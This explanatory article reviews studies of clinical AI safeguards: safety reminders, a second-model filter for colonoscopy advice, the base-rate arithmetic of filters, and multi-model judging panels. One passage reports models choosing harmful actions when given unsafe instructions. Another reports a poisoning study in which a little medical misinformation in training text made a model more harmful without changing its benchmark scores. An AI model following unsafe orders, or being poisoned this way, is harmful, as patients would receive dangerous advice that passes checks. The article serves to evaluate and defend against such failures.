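The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence or two of extra instruction. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this that a team led from Mount Sinai published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The team gave cases containing an unsafe instruction to 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and each model chose among safe and potentially harmful actions. For the woman on lisinopril, the unsafe instruction might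 be to renew her prescription as usual, and a safe choice would be to query the renewal with her doctor.

Brief reminders to verify or escalate requests that conflicted with safety lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices by about two-fifths, from 16.6% to 10.1%. The reminders helped 19 of the 20 models, so the result doesn't depend on one developer's product, but a hospital could still choose a model that they don't help.

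The researchers produced more than 10 million outputs by running the same 601 cases many times, so the experiment provides less evidence than a reader might assume from that total. Of the cases, 501 were variants of 50 templates, and the other 100 came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. The results differed between the two sets.

Answers also varied from one attempt to the next. In 80.4% of the groups of ten runs, the model gave the same category of response every time. In the rest, the category changed, sometimes between a safe action and a harmful one.

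The study mainly tests obedience. A reminder can get a model to use knowledge it already has, much as a one-line caution helped GPT-5 with invented details, but it can't supply a missing fact. The 10.1% figure also counts only harmful choices, so it doesn't show how often the reminder made models question sound orders.

The paper is presented as a proof of concept and does not estimate risk in real use, where most instructions are presumably sound. If one instruction in a hundred were unsafe, these rates would result in about 17 harmful choices per 10,000 instructions without the reminder and 10 with it.

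### A second model that screens the answers

*Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* (Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter on advice about preparing for a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Patients have to change their diet starting five days before the procedure and drink a laxative at set times. The researchers' hospital postpones about a fifth of colonoscopies because patients haven't followed the instructions.

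Each model played both the patient and the adviser, with the hospital's full instructions in the adviser's prompt. A physician, a resident and a medical student rated the answers in 50 conversations from each of four models. They called an error harmful if following it could plausibly lead to a badly prepared bowel, a broken fasting or medication rule, or a cancelled procedure.

The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 as the filter to flag wrong answers, harmful or not. They replaced every answer it rejected with a message telling the patient to contact their health care provider.

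| Model | Accuracy before | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | Sound answers blocked (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 68.1% | 33 of 251 | 11 | 43 |
| Llama 3.3 | 78.1% | 30 of 237 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.8% | 9 of 250 | 8 | 20 |
| o3 | 93.5% | 10 of 231 | 9 | 18 |

The filter stopped two-thirds of Mistral's harmful answers but only one each from GPT-4.1 and o3. Across all four models, 46 of 82 harmful answers got through. The filter caught 34 of 63 from the two weaker models and 2 of 19 from the two stronger ones. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though 19 answers are too few to support a firm conclusion.

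As in the hypothetical comparison of two models, the checker caught a smaller share of the better models' errors. It still missed fewer errors in total, because those models made far fewer. After filtering, Mistral's rate of harmful answers (4.4%) was close to o3's (3.9%), although their accuracy had differed by 25 points before filtering.

Without the filter, comparing the models by accuracy also overstated the difference in harm. The error rate was about 80% lower for o3 than for Mistral, but the rate of harmful answers was only 67% lower, because two-thirds of o3's wrong answers were harmful, compared with about two-fifths of Mistral's.

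Many of the harmful errors were omissions, such as not mentioning that the patient needs a driver or has to stop drinking fluids two hours before the procedure. Kaumenova and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors that DeepSeek missed, although omissions should be hard for a filter to spot, as they are for a person.

They did not count blocked sound answers against the filter. The last column is an estimate from their other results. DeepSeek rejected 9.3% of o3's answers across all 250 conversations, which would be about 21 of the 231 that people rated. The raters judged only three of the rejected answers wrong, so about 18 were sound. The filter therefore blocked roughly 18 sound answers to stop one harmful one.

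Some of those 18 may have had real faults. DeepSeek caught a few errors that the experts had let pass, including an answer that put Tylenol in the wrong class of painkiller. The estimate for Mistral is the roughest, because all of DeepSeek's rejections fell in 100 of its 250 conversations. The patients were simulated, and real ones might ask vaguer questions.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Three numbers determine what a filter does. The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of answers that are harmful. The *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of harmful answers that the filter stops, and the *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the share of good answers that it stops by mistake. Then

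harmful answers that pass = *b* × (1 − *s*)

good answers stopped = (1 − *b*) × *f*

share of stopped answers that were good = (1 − *b*) × *f* / [(1 − *b*) × *f* + *b* × *s*]

Kaumenova and colleagues compared DeepSeek's verdicts with expert ratings on 252 answers. The published rates imply that DeepSeek rejected 23 of 40 wrong answers and 18 of 212 good ones, a sensitivity of about 58% and a false-alarm rate of about 8.5%. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 answers if a filter stopped harmful answers at the first rate and good answers at the second.

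| Base rate | Harmful answers stopped | Harmful answers that pass | Good answers stopped | Share of stopped answers that were good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,160 | 840 | 680 | 37% |
| 10% | 580 | 420 | 765 | 57% |
| 4% | 232 | 168 | 816 | 78% |
| 1% | 58 | 42 | 842 | 94% |

As the model improves, the filter has fewer harmful answers to catch and slightly more good ones to reject by mistake. False alarms therefore stay at around 700 or 800, while useful rejections fall to almost zero. The colonoscopy estimates show the same trend, with sound answers making up about half of the rejections for Mistral and Llama, about 71% for GPT-4.1 and about 86% for o3.

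The table assumes that sensitivity stays at 58%, which favors the filter. If sensitivity fell to 10%, roughly DeepSeek's sensitivity to harmful answers from the two stronger models, then at a base rate of 1% the filter would stop 10 harmful answers and miss 90, with the same 842 false alarms.

A clinic could have a nurse read the rejected answers instead of sending patients a standard message. At a base rate of 1%, she would read about 15 good answers for every harmful one, and people start to miss things in this sort of task. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.6% for half of the rejections to be justified at that base rate, and raising the threshold for rejection usually lets more harmful answers pass.

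Whether a safeguard should block 15 good answers to stop one harmful one depends on the question. Doing so may be sensible for chest pain, where "call an ambulance" is a safe substitute. It is much less sensible for someone who wants to know at nine in the evening whether she can still drink apple juice.

A filter's published performance can also mislead a buyer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a filter by Alber and colleagues, who had added a tiny amount of medical misinformation to a model's training text. The altered model gave more harmful answers, but its scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The filter used biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of medical facts and the links between them. It caught 91.9% of the unsafe answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

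The 81.3% applies only when the share of unsafe answers is the same as in the test. If half of the test answers were unsafe, the filter's false-alarm rate was about 21%. Used with a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time, about 96% of the filter's rejections would then be false alarms. If one in ten test answers was unsafe, 72% of those rejections would be false alarms. To predict how many patients the filter will turn away, a hospital needs the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how often its own model gives unsafe answers.

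### Which model does the judging

Both rates also depend on which model is the judge. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models score 2,849 answers to medical test questions for seven kinds of harm, including false information, social harm such as stereotyping, and loss of privacy. Gemma 3 scored social harm about twice as high as the panel's average, and Qwen 2.5 Coder scored false information at 0.4 times the average. A clinic that used Qwen alone with the same cut-off would probably let through many false statements that another judge would stop.

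Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa deal with this by taking the median of the five judges' scores, so the system flags an answer for a given kind of harm only if at least three scores reach the cut-off. It flagged 13.4% of answers to MedQA questions and 2.9% of answers to biomedical research questions. The median protects against one judge's outlying score but not against an error that most of the judges share. The method also takes a lot of computation, with 35 model calls for each answer.

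Models can discuss a case with one another in addition to scoring it. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compared 12 single models with three councils of four models each on 100 eye cases, and measured both harm and correct diagnoses. The hope is that models from different companies will expose one another's mistakes, but the groups of three models in SaFE-Scale often made the same mistakes.

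### The safeguards side by side

The table compares these results with those of safeguards in other studies. "Before" means without the safeguard, except for the vote, where it means the best member of the trio on its own.

| Safeguard | Study | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder | Mount Sinai, per Nordqvist | Potentially harmful choices | 16.6% | 10.1% |
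| Cautionary prompt, six models | Omar and colleagues | Replies that accepted an invented detail | 66% | 44% |
| Cautionary prompt, GPT-5 | Omar, Agbareia and colleagues | Replies that accepted an invented detail | 65% | 7.7% |
| Curated evidence | Wind and colleagues | High-risk errors | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Standard retrieval | Wind and colleagues | High-risk errors | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Agentic retrieval | Wind and colleagues | High-risk errors | 12.0% | 10.3% |
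| Vote of three large models | Wind and colleagues | High-risk errors | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| Filter on Mistral Large | Kaumenova and colleagues | Harmful answers | 13.1% | 4.4% |
| Filter on o3 | Kaumenova and colleagues | Harmful answers | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Review by other models | Wu and colleagues | Overall performance | One general model | Better with well-chosen teams |
| Colour-coded warnings to clinicians | Korom and colleagues | Clinicians' treatment errors | 57% | 49% |
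| Written explanation for lay readers | Xu and colleagues | Accuracy lost when the verdict was wrong | 14.6 points | 21.1 points |

These rows can't be fairly ranked against each other. The cautionary prompt has the biggest drop, from 65% to 7.7%, but standard retrieval, with a drop of only 2.4 points, might prevent more errors in a clinic where invented details are rare. The curated evidence was written with the answers in view, so its result is only an upper limit. The row for colour-coded warnings counts the clinicians' mistakes, not the model's.

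The meaning of "harmful" differs between rows. It includes advice that leads to a cancelled appointment in the colonoscopy study, while in Wind and colleagues' study it is based on one radiologist's labels.

The safeguards also act on different errors, so a clinic would normally combine several. Retrieval can supply a fact the model lacks, a reminder can keep it from following a bad instruction, and a second model can add a step the first left out. A filter that only accepts or rejects answers can't add missing information, which is a serious limit when most of the severe errors are omissions.

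Combining safeguards helps less if they miss the same errors. Suppose a filter stops 58% of harmful drafts and a doctor, working without it, would catch a third, as in the experiment with drafted replies to patients. If the two catch errors independently, 28% of the harmful drafts reach patients (0.42 × 0.67). If the filter already stops every error the doctor would have caught, 42% reach patients, and her review adds nothing. Both could easily miss an omission in a draft that reads well, and a doctor who knows that a filter has approved the draft may read it less carefully. To find out how much the two overlap, a hospital would have to give its filter and its doctors the same drafts with known errors, then test the doctors again with drafts they know the filter has passed.
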